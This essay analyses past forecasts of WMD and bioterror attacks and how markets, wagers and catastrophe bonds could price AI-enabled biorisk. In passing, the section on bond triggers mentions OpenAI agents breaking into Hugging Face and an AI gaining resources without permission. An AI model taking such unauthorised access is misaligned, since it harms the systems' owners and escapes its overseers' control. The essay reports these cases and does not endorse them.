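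Some people who repeated the figure left out the words "as high as". CBS News reported 50% as the experts' own conclusion, and twenty years later *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* described it as their estimate. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, collected many retellings of the survey, some of which made other mistakes. Edieal Pinker's *An Analysis of Terror Warnings* placed the nuclear attack in the United States, although Lugar had asked about the whole world. A library's blog reported a 30% to 40% chance of an attack as a 30% to 40% increase in the likelihood of one.

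The survey also had critics at the time. Baxter and colleagues quote Carl Bialik of the Wall Street Journal, who argued in 2005 that arms experts have a natural bias toward overstating risk, because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. Nearly four fifths of Lugar's respondents thought their own country spent too little on stopping the spread of such weapons, and none thought it spent too much. But Lugar didn't attribute the answers, so no respondent could gain prominence by giving a frightening one. Any such bias would have to come from the benefit to the field as a whole, or from the kind of people who enter it.

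No nuclear, major biological or dirty-bomb attack took place by 2010 or by 2015. The chemical questions are harder to settle. In 2007 insurgents in Iraq blew up trucks carrying chlorine and killed dozens of people, most of whom died from the blast rather than the gas. A resolver would have to decide whether these were chemical attacks with numerous fatalities or ordinary bombings. The resolver of a question about AI would face a similar problem in deciding whether a chatbot had made any difference.

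In December 2009, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid. That judgment is too harsh on the typical respondent, because the median estimates implied that five years without any of the four attacks was slightly more likely than not.

### The commission of 2008

In December 2008, a US congressional commission on weapons of mass destruction and terrorism, led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, published *World at Risk*. The report said it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". The commission thought the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear.

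The prediction drew more attention than the recommendations. According to ASIS's *Nuclear Threat* (2009), several experts at a counterterrorism conference doubted that the risk was so high. Jane Harman, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on terrorism, said it was time "to retire the fear card". Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* reports that Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, objected that the forecast depended on a government estimate in which the attack could be a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people". Graham answered that the anthrax letters of 2001 killed only five people but cost the government and the economy billions of dollars.

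Other statements by the commission require a much more serious attack for the forecast to come true. The Belfer Center's *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee* presents the forecast as the answer to a question about a "successful" nuclear or biological attack. In January 2010, the WMD Commission's *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* described the likely event as an attack that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies", which a letter that kills one person would not do.

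The difference matters because 2013 brought several borderline cases. In April, someone mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator, but nobody was hurt. The same month, bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people, and prosecutors charged the surviving bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, which US criminal law defines to include ordinary bombs. In August, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, but Western governments blamed the Syrian state, not terrorists. A generous resolver could have counted either of the first two cases as a yes, but the answer is clearly no under the commission's own description from 2010.

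### Metaculus from 2016

In June 2016 Metaculus opened several questions on pandemics and bioterrorism. Its users gave a 32% chance of an attack with a genetically engineered virus by 2020, a 15% chance of a reported theft of a potential bioterror agent in the United States by then, and a 5% chance of an attack against crops or livestock by then. They also gave a 29% chance that a terrorist group would reportedly obtain a viable sample of a bioweapon. All four questions resolved no.

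The crowd thought an attack with an engineered virus was twice as likely as a reported theft of an agent, which is strange because such an attack is about the hardest kind to carry out. But different people answered each question, and the middle half of the forecasts for the engineered virus ran from 19% to 43%, so any one of these numbers deserves little weight.

The two most striking forecasts in the series were the 50% for a "significant" bioterror attack by 2025 and the 15% for a "devastating" one. Metaculus listed the "devastating" question as closed and awaiting resolution in autumn 2024, and the "significant" one at the end of that year. No bioterror attack in those years was devastating in any ordinary sense. "Significant" is vaguer, and a lenient resolver might count a scare over a poisoned letter.

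In the same series, Metaculus users gave a 10% chance of "a major naturally-originated pandemic" by 2026, a fifth of the chance they gave a significant bioterror attack. Covid-19 began about three and a half years after the series opened, but this question was also unresolved in late 2024. Because it specifies "naturally-originated", it could be held up by the same dispute over Covid-19's origin that delayed the Rees–Pinker wager. If it resolves yes, forecasters will have greatly underestimated the risk of a natural pandemic and, apparently, overestimated the risk of bioterrorism.

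### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Bridget Williams and the institute, describes the tournament's 14 biological questions. Some asked whether a state or a non-state actor would use a bioweapon that killed at least 1,000 people, or at least 100,000. For pathogens that escape from laboratories, the organisers planned to weight each outbreak by a panel's estimate of the probability that it had come from a laboratory, so an outbreak with a 30% chance would count as 0.3 of an event.

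Participants disagreed about which past events to count. Most counted only attacks that would have met the question's criteria, so their base rate was zero for almost every kind of attack. The exception was a state attack causing 1,000 deaths, for which they usually cited Japan's use of bioweapons against China in the Second World War. Others wanted to include failed attempts, or even cases where attackers would have used a bioweapon if they could have obtained one.

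The biorisk experts and the superforecasters gave fairly similar forecasts for bioweapon attacks and laboratory leaks but differed widely on the overall danger. The experts' median chance that disease would drive humanity to extinction by 2100 was 1.01%, about 84 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. Only seven biorisk experts answered that question at the end, and the organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, so the 1.01% is weak evidence of what biologists in general think. Williams suggests that one or both groups failed to connect their overall estimate with their estimates for particular routes. The experts may also have been thinking of routes the tournament didn't ask about.

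One way to choose between the groups is to compare how well they forecast questions that have already resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* tried this with the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known. Some of these were about bioweapons, but most of the published detail concerns AI and climate technology.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. But individual forecasters were less accurate than forecasts that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median forecast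 may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it was not more accurate than extending the trend.

Participants' short-run accuracy also had little relationship to their views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The short-run scores therefore can't yet help anyone decide whether to trust the 1.01% or the 0.012% forecast. The next batch of questions comes due in 2030.

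The success of the "no change" rule is less impressive than it sounds because, as the institute explains, many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The rule would also have predicted no pandemic in 2020, and it did badly wherever something changed quickly. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

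### Predictions about AI-enabled attacks

Few people on either side have given both a date and a probability for an AI-assisted attack. Dario Amodei came fairly close in July 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that there was a substantial risk of AI supplying the missing knowledge for large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. The three years ended in July 2026. No such attack has happened, and AI-assisted attacks so far have been small, but Amodei's prediction was about AI's ability to help, not about whether an attack would happen. He also gave no number for "substantial risk," so nobody can score the prediction. The Manifold question on end-to-end plans for making bioweapons is based on this testimony and sets a deadline of the end of 2026.

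In the play-money market *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access*, a handful of traders gave a 63% chance that a study would find that language models make it far easier for people to access pandemic agents. The Active Site laboratory trial began four days before the deadline and later found that AI gave novices no significant advantage. That result makes 63% look high, although the trial tested harmless tasks and came too late to settle the question.

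Sceptics have mostly avoided dates as well. When Peppin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that AI models posed no "immediate" risk, they did not say how long that would remain true. The sceptical forecasts with deadlines were about AI's abilities, and several were badly wrong, including the 2.3% probability for the Olympiad and the expectation that AI would not match top virologists on a written test until after 2030.

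The people who expected attacks soon were wrong about attackers, and others were wrong to expect slow progress in AI. Forecasting an AI-enabled attack requires a view on both attackers and AI. The failed warnings of 2008 are evidence about attackers, so they don't justify ignoring AI. Likewise, past underestimates of AI don't by themselves justify expecting an epidemic.

### Scoring a rare event

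The table lists the forecasts of attacks in date order, with the Brier score each gets if the outcome is "no". For the survey, it gives the median forecasts for the ten-year horizon.

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Deadline | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate survey, 2005 | Attack with a nuclear explosion | 20% | 2015 | No | 0.04 |
| Senate survey, 2005 | Major biological attack, numerous deaths | 20% | 2015 | No | 0.04 |
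| Senate survey, 2005 | Major chemical attack, numerous deaths | 15% | 2015 | Disputable | 0.02 if no |
| Senate survey, 2005 | Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 40% | 2015 | No | 0.16 |
| US commission, 2008 | Terrorist use of a weapon of mass destruction | Over 50% | End of 2013 | No, on its 2010 description | Over 0.25 |
| Online crowd, 2016 | Terrorists reportedly obtain a bioweapon sample | 29% | Resolved January 2019 | No | 0.08 |
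| Online crowd, 2016 | Attack with an engineered virus | 32% | By 2020 | No | 0.10 |
| Online crowd, 2016 | Reported theft of an agent in the US | 15% | By 2020 | No | 0.02 |
| Online crowd, 2016 | Attack on crops or livestock | 5% | By 2020 | No | 0.003 |
| Online crowd, 2016 | "Significant" bioterror attack | 50% | By 2025 | Open in late 2024 | 0.25 if no |
| Online crowd, 2016 | "Devastating" bioterror attack | 15% | By 2025 | Open in late 2024 | 0.02 if no |

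When every outcome is "no", whoever gives the lowest probability gets the best Brier score. A forecaster who had said 1% every time would have scored 0.0001 on each question, far better than the commission. A forecaster who had said 0% would have scored better still, and could have done so without knowing anything about terrorism.

Over a very long run the scores do correct themselves, because an honest probability gets the best average. If the true yearly chance is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the expected score is:

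*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first part is unavoidable luck, and the second is the penalty for being wrong. Squaring makes that penalty tiny when the true chance and the forecast are both small. If the true chance is 1% a year, a forecaster who always says 1% has an average score of 0.0099, and one who always says 0% has an average score of 0.0100. Telling them apart by their scores would take thousands of years of outcomes.

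The same thing happens with the two forecasts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 0.3% a year and 1.5% a year. Lower scores are better. In a year without an epidemic of that size, the 0.3% forecast scores 0.000009 and the 1.5% forecast scores 0.000225, so the 0.3% forecast gains a lead of about 0.0002. In a year with one, they score 0.994 and 0.970, so the 1.5% forecast gains 0.024. A single epidemic would erase the lead that the 0.3% forecast had built up over 110 years without one.

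Some tournaments instead use a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. It punishes false certainty much more harshly. Anyone who said 0% before an attack gets an infinitely bad score, which removes the temptation to answer zero to everything. But it doesn't make evidence arrive any faster, because attacks are rare. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* cites JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, for the similar view that checking predictions of rare events such as bioterrorism against the past yields little signal.

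### What quiet years can show

Quiet years are still evidence, and a likelihood ratio measures how much. It compares how probable the quiet was under one view with how probable it was under the other. If the yearly risk is constant, *n* quiet years favour 0.3% over 1.5% by a ratio of:

(0.997 ÷ 0.985)^*n* ≈ 1.0122^*n*

One quiet year favours the lower figure by 1.012 to 1, so someone who began evenly split between the two views would become 50.3% confident in the lower one. The ratio reaches 1.13 to 1 after ten quiet years, 2 to 1 after about 57, and 20 to 1 after about 247. The evenly split person's yearly forecast would fall only from 0.9%, halfway between the two figures, to 0.7% after 57 quiet years. One year with an epidemic would favour the higher figure by 5 to 1.

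The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but it would change over time. In 1969, 57 years before 2026, scientists had not yet learned to splice genes. A lack of attacks in the 1970s is weak evidence about the risk when companies sell synthetic DNA and chatbots explain how to use it.

The problem is worse for AI. Suppose one person thinks the yearly risk has always been 0.3% and will stay there, while another thinks it was 0.3% until now but will be 1.5% from 2027 because of AI. Both views give the same probability of an attack for every year through 2026, so the likelihood ratio for the whole historical record is 1. A long period without attacks is therefore not evidence against the claim that AI is about to raise the risk.

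Forecasts of high risk are much easier to test. If the commission's forecast is taken as exactly 50% over five years, the five quiet years that followed favoured a yearly risk of 0.3% over it by nearly 2 to 1. Because the two estimates were so far apart, five years provided as much evidence as 57 would for closer estimates. Four of Lugar's respondents gave at least 97% for a major biological attack within ten years, and ten quiet years favoured the 0.3% estimate over theirs by about 32 to 1. But his median respondent gave 10% over five years, which implies a yearly risk of about 2.1%. If that risk had stayed constant, the 21 quiet years since 2005 would favour 0.3% by less than 1.5 to 1.

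### Exaggeration, prevention or too few cases

The commission probably exaggerated the risk, and it is very hard to deny that the respondents who were nearly certain of an attack did too. The 50% for a "significant" attack would also look too high if Metaculus resolves that question as no. The evidence that the other forecasts were exaggerated is weaker. Leaving out the disputable chemical question, seven questions in the table have a clear "no" and a probability below 50%. Their probabilities add up to 1.6 expected attacks or incidents, and none occurred. If all seven forecasts were correct and the events were independent, that would happen about 15% of the time. If the risks rise and fall together, as Lugar thought, seven noes would be more likely still. These results lean toward exaggeration without establishing it, and the crowd's 10% for a natural pandemic shows that the same people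 could also be too calm.

People who issue warnings most often defend them by saying that the warnings worked. The WMD Commission's forecast is the only one in the table whose wording allows for this, because it applied only if the world failed to act. In January 2010 the commission gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack, which meant "no attention or action taken", and said that the risk had continued to grow. It also credited the government with progress on preventing biological attacks and praised President Obama's efforts on nuclear weapons. Prevention is therefore a more believable explanation for the absence of nuclear attacks than for the absence of biological attacks, unless the government did much better after 2010.

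Prevention is a weaker excuse for the other forecasts. Lugar's respondents gave unconditional probabilities, so they should already have allowed for whatever prevention they expected. By 2005 the programme Lugar had helped to create had destroyed 6,624 Soviet nuclear warheads, by his count, and most of the respondents surely knew about it. Prevention excuses their forecasts only if governments did more than the respondents had expected. It is also hard to believe that any government tightened controls on its laboratories because of a combined forecast of 32% from 81 people on a website.

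A warning that allows for prevention is testable only if its author says in advance what would count as acting decisively. The commission could have named the programmes it wanted funded and a deadline, and withdrawn its forecast if Congress met the deadline. Bettors could likewise agree to return the stakes if such a condition were met. Without one, the warning can't be shown wrong, because its author can credit five years without an attack to people having heeded it.

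The small number of cases is the best explanation for the results of the forecasts at 20% or below, and it limits what those results show about both sceptics' and worried people's forecasts. Four forecasts of 20% would all fail 41% of the time even if each probability were exactly right, so four failures are not strong evidence that the forecasts were wrong. Likewise, a sceptic who said 1% and saw no attack has not shown that 1% was a better estimate than 5%. Today's estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% a year are lower than almost all those in the table, so they are even harder to check this way.

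The table also has fewer independent predictions than rows, because four rows come from one survey and six from one website. Even the survey and the commission were not fully separate, since Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of nuclear terrorism, answered Lugar's questions and later served on the commission.

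## How a market would price the risk

It would take more than a century of outcomes to tell a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%. Some people hope to use market prices instead, since they are available immediately, but a price reflects the return traders want for tying up their money as well as the chance of an attack. For a risk this small, that return can be larger than the risk itself.

### The cost of waiting

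Suppose a contract pays $1 after *T* years if an attack has happened by then. Let *q* be the price of the yes side and *p* the probability of an attack. Someone who sells yes is in effect buying no, so she pays 1 − *q* now and collects $1 with probability 1 − *p*. If she could earn a return of *r* a year elsewhere, the lowest yes price she will accept is:

*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*T*

A buyer who wants the same return will pay at most *p* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*T*. The table gives both prices for a one-year contract and a 4% return.

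| Chance of an attack | Most a buyer will pay | Least a seller will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 cents | 3.8 cents |
| 0.3% | 0.3 cents | 4.1 cents |
| 1.5% | 1.4 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 10% | 9.6 cents | 13.5 cents |

Two people who agree about the risk never trade, because the seller always wants 3.8 cents more than the buyer will pay. This gap arises because the two traders must put up $1 between them today for a yes contract and a no contract that together pay $1 in a year, which is worth only about 96 cents now.

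People who disagree can trade only if the buyer's probability exceeds the seller's by at least (1 + *r*)^*T* − 1, which is four percentage points for one year. Someone who says 1.5% therefore can't bet against someone who says 0.3%, or even against someone who thinks an attack is impossible. The redrafted question about 1,000 deaths would usually tie up stakes for four years, from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, so the gap would have to be at least 17 points. If the seller says 1%, the buyer has to say at least 18%.

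A reader can run the calculation backwards from a price to find the probability at which a seller breaks even. A price of 5 cents on a one-year contract implies a probability of 1.2%. On a four-year contract, 5 cents is too low for any probability, because a seller would need at least 14.5 cents to match a 4% annual return elsewhere even if an attack were impossible. Some traders sell for less anyway, perhaps because they expect to get out early or have no better use for the money. Their prices depend on their patience as well as their beliefs about the risk.

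Interest on stakes shrinks the gap. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, initially at about 4%, and Polymarket later introduced a similar reward on selected long-running markets. If a platform pays 3% and traders could earn 4% elsewhere, they lose only one percentage point a year by betting. The person who says 0.3% would then sell at 1.3 cents, and the person who says 1.5% would pay up to 1.5 cents, so a trade between them is just possible. But if they would otherwise hold stocks that they expect to return 7%, they give up three points a year even at 4% interest. A platform can also change its rate, so traders can't be sure what a four-year stake will earn.

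Interest doesn't explain why long shots are overpriced. Bürgi and colleagues found heavy losses among buyers of cheap Kalshi contracts within about ten days of each market's close, and ten days' interest on a dollar at 4% is only about a tenth of a cent. The traders seem to have overpaid for the long shots, and on a contract lasting several years this error would come on top of the interest lost while waiting.

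People may also pay extra for a contract that pays out when they most need money. If a dollar after an attack is worth *k* times as much to traders as a dollar otherwise, the price before interest is:

*q* = *kp* ÷ (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

A price of 1.5 cents then fits a risk of 1.5% if *k* is 1, or 0.5% if *k* is 3. An airline might well value the money that highly, since an epidemic would ground its planes. In an extinction bet *k* is zero, so the price would be zero however likely the event was.

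### Wagers paid in advance

In the best-known bet on AI catastrophe, Caplan and Yudkowsky got round that last problem by having Caplan, the sceptic, pay first. Under their terms, Caplan wins even if someone deliberately misuses an AI they control to end the world, because Yudkowsky was betting only on an AI that nobody controls.

In the comments on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the wager differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world. He accepted that it might be useful for two well-known people to put their predictions on record. But Yudkowsky replied that the bet did not necessarily express a strong view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, and was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's perfect betting record for humanity's benefit.

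A larger bet of this kind falls due in January 2028. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes paying €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation Grilo chooses, €20,000 adjusted for inflation. Doubling the money in three years and eight months is a return of about 21% a year above inflation.

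Colbourn put the chance of not having to repay at about 50%, and those terms seem to show that he thought extinction very likely. But a commenter objected that he could have borrowed the €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn would owe nothing after an extinction in either case, so a loan would have been cheaper however likely he thought extinction was. In the commenter's view, the market for this bet is the market for four-year personal loans.

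Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans secured on his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year, a rate that could change. He also wanted a public bet to show that he was serious, and thought money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do more than twice as much good as money given in 2028. The 21% therefore combines his fear of extinction, his poor access to credit and the value he put on publicity, and nobody can tell from the bet's terms alone how much each contributed.

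The biggest risk to Grilo was also unrelated to AI. He guessed that the chance of human extinction was one in ten million a year. To do better than the 5% a year he might have earned on shares, he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised sum, and he expected to get about 90% of the possible benefit. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 with other people but struggled to find a way to guarantee payment. He had heard that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable. Holding the money with a third party would defeat the purpose, since someone who has to set aside €20,000 to receive €10,000 could donate €10,000 of it instead.

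Bettors on misuse could use the same arrangement, with a loan that the borrower doesn't have to repay if an attack happens. A lender who could earn 4% elsewhere would charge 4.3% if she thought the yearly risk was 0.3%, and 5.6% if she thought it was 1.5%. The rates offered to two borrowers with different incomes could easily differ by more than those 1.3 percentage points, so the rate would depend more on who was borrowing than on the risk of an attack.

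### A bond against AI catastrophe

A catastrophe bond is much like this loan, except that the money stays in safe assets. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue such bonds. A developer sets up a separate company solely to hold the investors' money. Each year the developer pays the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the company releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond matures.

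This removes two of the difficulties with private wagers. The investors' money is already set aside, so the developer doesn't have to trust them to pay after a disaster. In existing bonds the money also normally earns interest in the meantime, so investors don't need an extra 4% for having it tied up. The spread, which is the interest they charge above the safe rate, is payment for taking the risk. If investors cared only about average returns and would lose everything in an attack, they would charge a spread of about 0.3% for a yearly risk of 0.3%.

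Real investors charge much more, especially for risks that they don't understand. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year, which is the share of their money that investors would lose in an average year. The proposal then adds four to six times that amount:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support $500 million of cover at a coupon of 10%, or about $350 million at 14%. The average payout would be $7 million to $10 million a year, so at least four fifths of the premium would pay investors for accepting uncertainty.

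The proposal doesn't derive the 2% from any model of attacks or accidents. It also doesn't settle which disasters would count, and an expected loss has little meaning without that. A 2% chance of losing everything and a 20% chance of losing a tenth both give an expected loss of 2%. If a bond sold at 12%, that would show that investors were willing to accept 12%, but not that they put the expected loss at 2%. A 12% return implies an expected loss of 1.7% if investors charge seven times the expected loss in total, but 5.5% if they charge 2.2 times, as they have for some terrorism risk.

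AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might be, but investors could also stay away because the terms were vague, or because they suspected that the developer knew about dangers it hadn't disclosed. Many of them will already own shares in AI companies, and the proposal acknowledges that a disaster large enough to trigger the bond would probably reduce the value of those shares too. It suggests that investors could hedge by betting against technology stocks, but they would want a higher coupon to cover the cost.

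Part of the coupon would also depend on an index of each developer's safety practices, built from independent audits. Developers with better practices would pay less, and this incentive to improve may be the best argument for the bonds. But the index would make the coupon less useful as a forecast, because a change in the coupon might reflect the auditors' scoring rather than a change in investors' beliefs.

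The amounts are small relative to the scale of the disasters. Righetti's central estimate for a terrorist epidemic was 2.5 million deaths, so $500 million would come to $200 per death. Anthropic alone agreed to pay $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a copyright case. Investors could provide more, since the market for catastrophe bonds and similar securities reached a record $136 billion that year, according to Bloomberg's *Surge in Hedge Fund Money Transforms an Old Insurance Market* (2026). According to AI Frontiers, the market for AI bonds could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

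Ordinary insurance has a different pricing problem, because the lowest offer comes from the most optimistic insurer. *Secondary Risk Markets*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a woman who wants to borrow a $1,000 camera. One insurer puts the chance that she breaks it at 5% and another at 9%. She pays the first insurer $51, and the second insurer's higher estimate has no effect on the price. Car insurers who charge too little soon lose money and correct their prices, but an insurer of catastrophic risk might not learn that it charged too little until the catastrophe had happened.

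The essay proposes that anyone who insures a dangerous activity should have to offer the same risk for sale to others. The more worried insurer would buy some of it, and the price might settle at around 7%, or $70. A commenter pointed out that a side bet between insurers doesn't by itself make the borrower pay more, so the rules would also have to make her pay the new price. The author calls the idea half-baked and concedes that it fails for extinction. It is more promising for misuse, because the insurers would still be in business afterwards, but it would need at least two insurers willing to quote a price.

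### What would release the money

AI Frontiers discusses three possible payout triggers: a court award, a measurable event, and total losses across the industry. Most of its examples involve AI systems that go wrong by themselves, and the triggers work less well for misuse. In a hypothetical attack, a small group uses one company's chatbot and another company's open-weight model to plan the spread of a disease, which then kills 5,000 people.

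A bond tied to a court award would pay out only if a court ordered the chatbot's developer to compensate the victims. The victims would have to show that the chatbot made a difference and that the company was legally responsible. If the court accepted that the chatbot helped but decided that the killers alone were to blame, the bond would pay nothing. The court might instead hold the company responsible for failing to warn the police, and the bond would then pay out for something other than the chatbot's help. If the company settled, there would be no award, but a bond that also counted settlements would let the company influence when its investors lost their money.

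The bond could also be slow to pay out. Several terrorism bonds have run for three years, and a case of this size could easily take longer, so the investors' money would have to stay locked up past the bond's normal end while the victims waited.

A bond triggered by a measurable event would settle faster. The proposal's example is an AI that gains access to resources above some limit without permission. That might have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, but not the invented attack, in which the AI systems only answered questions. Nobody can measure a chatbot's contribution to an attack the way meteorologists measure a hurricane's wind speed. The bond could use the number of deaths instead, which investigators could establish fairly quickly, but it would then pay the same amount after an attack planned entirely from books.

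The industry-wide version would pay once losses due to AI passed a set total. Nobody would have to work out whether the chatbot or the open-weight model had mattered more, which is an advantage here, but someone would still have to decide whether the losses were due to AI. Thousands of ordinary frauds could also add up to the total in a year with no attack, and careful developers would share the cost of a careless one's mistakes.

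AI Frontiers suggests early bonds may combine triggers, for example by moving the money into escrow after a measurable event and paying it out once a court confirms liability. For misuse, 1,000 deaths in one attack could move the money into escrow, and two official declarations that AI materially helped could trigger the payout. Every attack that large would then freeze investors' money, even if AI played no part. If the chance of such an attack is 2% a year and a freeze costs investors a tenth of their money in lost income, they would want another 0.2 percentage points of return a year to cover freezes alone. That is two thirds of the median expert's 0.3% estimate for the epidemic itself.

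### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

Investors have already taken on the risk of a pandemic. After the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, the World Bank created a fund to get money to poor countries early in an epidemic. In July 2017 it bought $425 million of cover, $320 million through bonds and the rest through similar contracts called swaps. The larger class of bonds paid investors 6.5% above a standard interbank rate, according to Artemis, a news site about catastrophe bonds.

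The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a payout after a coronavirus outbreak. At least 12 weeks had to have passed since the outbreak began. Deaths in the countries covered had to reach 250, with at least 20 in each of two countries. More than a fifth of the cases had to be confirmed, and an independent firm had to find that cases were growing exponentially.

Covid-19 met the growth condition in the period that began on 31 March 2020. The firm also needed the following week's data, so it did not report until mid-April. On 27 April, almost 17 weeks after China informed the World Health Organization of the outbreak, the fund allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries. They had received all the money by the end of September. The payout was less than half of the $425 million because the larger class covered coronaviruses for only a sixth of its value.

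*The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) collects criticisms of the World Bank's pandemic bonds. An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo had killed 1,700 people by July 2019, but the bonds paid nothing because fewer than 20 people had died in a second country. The economist Lawrence Summers, formerly of the World Bank, called the scheme "an embarrassing mistake". One campaign group calculated that the scheme cost $39 million a year for cover with an expected payout of $20 million. The World Bank did not renew the scheme.

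The criticism about price is much weaker than the criticism about delay. Paying about twice the expected loss is normal for a catastrophe bond. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, and the bonds paid out $1.83 for every dollar of premium, though only because a pandemic started a few months before the cover ended. The criticism about delay is stronger because the scheme was meant to provide money early, and its conditions made an early payout impossible.

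Seventeen weeks is still very fast compared with the wager between Rees and Pinker, which concerned the same pandemic and took until 2025 to settle. The bonds paid sooner because none of the World Bank's conditions depended on where the virus came from. A bond on AI misuse would have to include a condition about cause, or it would cover attacks in general. Settling it would probably require both slow counting, as with the pandemic bonds, and an argument about cause like the one over the Wuhan laboratory.

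### Terrorism bonds and official certification

Terrorism bonds are the closest precedent. Pool Re, a British reinsurer with government backing, covers other insurers against terrorist attacks. In February 2019 it sold the first bond devoted to terrorism. According to Insurance Journal's *U.K.'s Pool Re Sells Terrorism Risk Catastrophe Bond* (2019), the £75 million bond paid 5.9% and covered chemical, biological and cyber attacks as well as bombs. Investors would start to lose money if Pool Re's losses passed £500 million in a year. Artemis' *Baltic PCC Limited (Series 2019)* puts the chance of that at 3.05% and the expected loss at 2.71%.

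Counter Terror Business' *Pool Re issues £75 million terrorism reinsurance bond* reports that Pool Re modelled the risk itself instead of using an outside firm, with a model that Cranfield University had calibrated by simulating the movement of fluids. Simulations like these can estimate how far a blast or a cloud of gas would spread through a street, but not how often terrorists will attack. The 3.05% must therefore also depend on a judgement about how often they will, made by Pool Re, the company buying the protection.

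Pool Re has since sold three more bonds. Pool Re (2025) announced its third bond, for £100 million at 5.90%, and Artemis' *Pool Re secures £100m of terrorism retro* gives the terms of the fourth. The table compares three of Pool Re's bonds with an American bond from 2026 and the AI proposal.

| Bond | Cover | Expected yearly loss | Yearly payment to investors | Payment ÷ expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
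| Pool Re, 2019 | £75 million | 2.71% | 5.9% | 2.2 |
| Pool Re, 2025 | £100 million | 2.54% | 5.9% | 2.3 |
| Pool Re, 2026 | £100 million | 2.52% | 5.5% | 2.2 |
| AXA XL, 2026 (terrorism and hurricanes) | $67.5 million | 2.16% | 6% | 2.8 |
| AI proposal | $350–500 million | 2% (assumed) | 10–14% | 5–7 |

Across all four Pool Re bonds, investors received between 2.18 and 2.32 times the expected loss. The narrow range suggests they largely accepted the modelled figure and applied the market's usual multiple. If so, the price of a terrorism bond contains little information about terrorism beyond what is in the model. An AI bond would have the same weakness until several independent groups had modelled the risk.

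The Pool Re bonds also cover a different kind of harm. Artemis reports that they pay for damage to commercial property, and only if the British government certifies that the cause was terrorism. It says the 2025 bond covers nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, as well as physical damage from hacking. A bomb in a financial district could easily cost £500 million, but a disease that killed thousands might damage very little property, apart from buildings that needed decontamination, and might never trigger the bond.

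Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), the government shares insurers' losses only from attacks that the Treasury Secretary certifies. In the forms for its *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call*, the Treasury therefore asks insurers about cover for "certified acts of terrorism". The Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, so a bond that relied on certification would not have counted it as a terrorist attack.

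The first catastrophe bond to cover American terrorism directly pays for an attack only if it is certified under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA). Artemis' *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond* (2026) describes how the insurer AXA XL bought $67.5 million of protection that pays according to losses across the whole insurance industry. TRIA expires in 2027, but the bond runs until June 2028. The House of Representatives has passed an extension to 2034, which has not yet become law. If the extension fails, there may be nobody with the authority to certify an attack in the bond's last months.

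The same $67.5 million covers both terrorism and hurricanes, so the bond's price isn't a forecast of terrorism either. The 2.16% is the expected loss from both together. Artemis gives no separate figure for attacks, and hurricanes may account for nearly all of the total.

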